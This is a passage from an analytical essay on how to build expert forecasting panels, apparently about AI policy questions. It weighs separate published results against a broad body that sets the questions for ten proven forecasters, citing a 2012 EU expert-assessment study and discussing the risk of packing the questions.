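0.45 × [100(1 − s) − 200s] = 45 − 135s.

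This beats panel B only if s is below 5%, and panel A only if s is below 11%. Printing each group's past scores next to its forecast might keep s low, but people often prefer experts who agree with them to experts with better qualifications. Visible disagreement may also reduce trust. Separate results are therefore safer when the groups are about equally accurate, or when readers want to understand the disagreement and don't need a single figure to act on.

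The last option is to have the candidates join a broad body that chooses the questions, definitions and deadlines, while the ten proven forecasters supply the answers. The candidates gain real influence, but their forecasting errors can't affect the result. This follows Burke's distinction between stakeholders and peer reviewers. It also passes the publicity test easily, since the panel can say exactly why each person is there. The Union of Concerned Scientists recommends similar openness for federal committees, with appointment letters that state whether a member speaks as an expert or for a stakeholder group.

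Some evidence suggests that experts working without outsiders overlook questions that others would raise. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* (Keune, Gutleb and colleagues, 2012) describes an EU project in which specialists assessed the health effects of chemicals and climate change. Of the 22 who answered an evaluation, 14 thought the process had missed nothing important, and the five who named gaps mostly named technical ones. Only one raised an ethical issue, whether it is acceptable to expose children to a possibly harmful flame retardant to prevent fires. The project didn't include a broader group for comparison, so it doesn't show that such a group would have asked better questions.

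In the model, better questions could raise both the forecast's value and the chance that it is used. If the ten currently forecast national job losses but the ministry needs figures for one region, even a perfect forecast may have little value.

Running two bodies takes more time and money than running one, and a public that distrusts the ten may go on distrusting their answers, whoever wrote the questions. No experiment has tested whether having a say in the questions makes people more likely to accept the forecast. A broad body might also choose large questions that nobody can score over smaller, scorable ones, so it needs at least one member who knows how to write questions that will resolve.

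Packing also remains possible, because whoever controls the questions can ask only about AI's harms or only about its benefits. Even perfectly accurate answers would then give a one-sided picture. The organiser can make this easier to detect by publishing the questions the body rejected along with the ones it chose.
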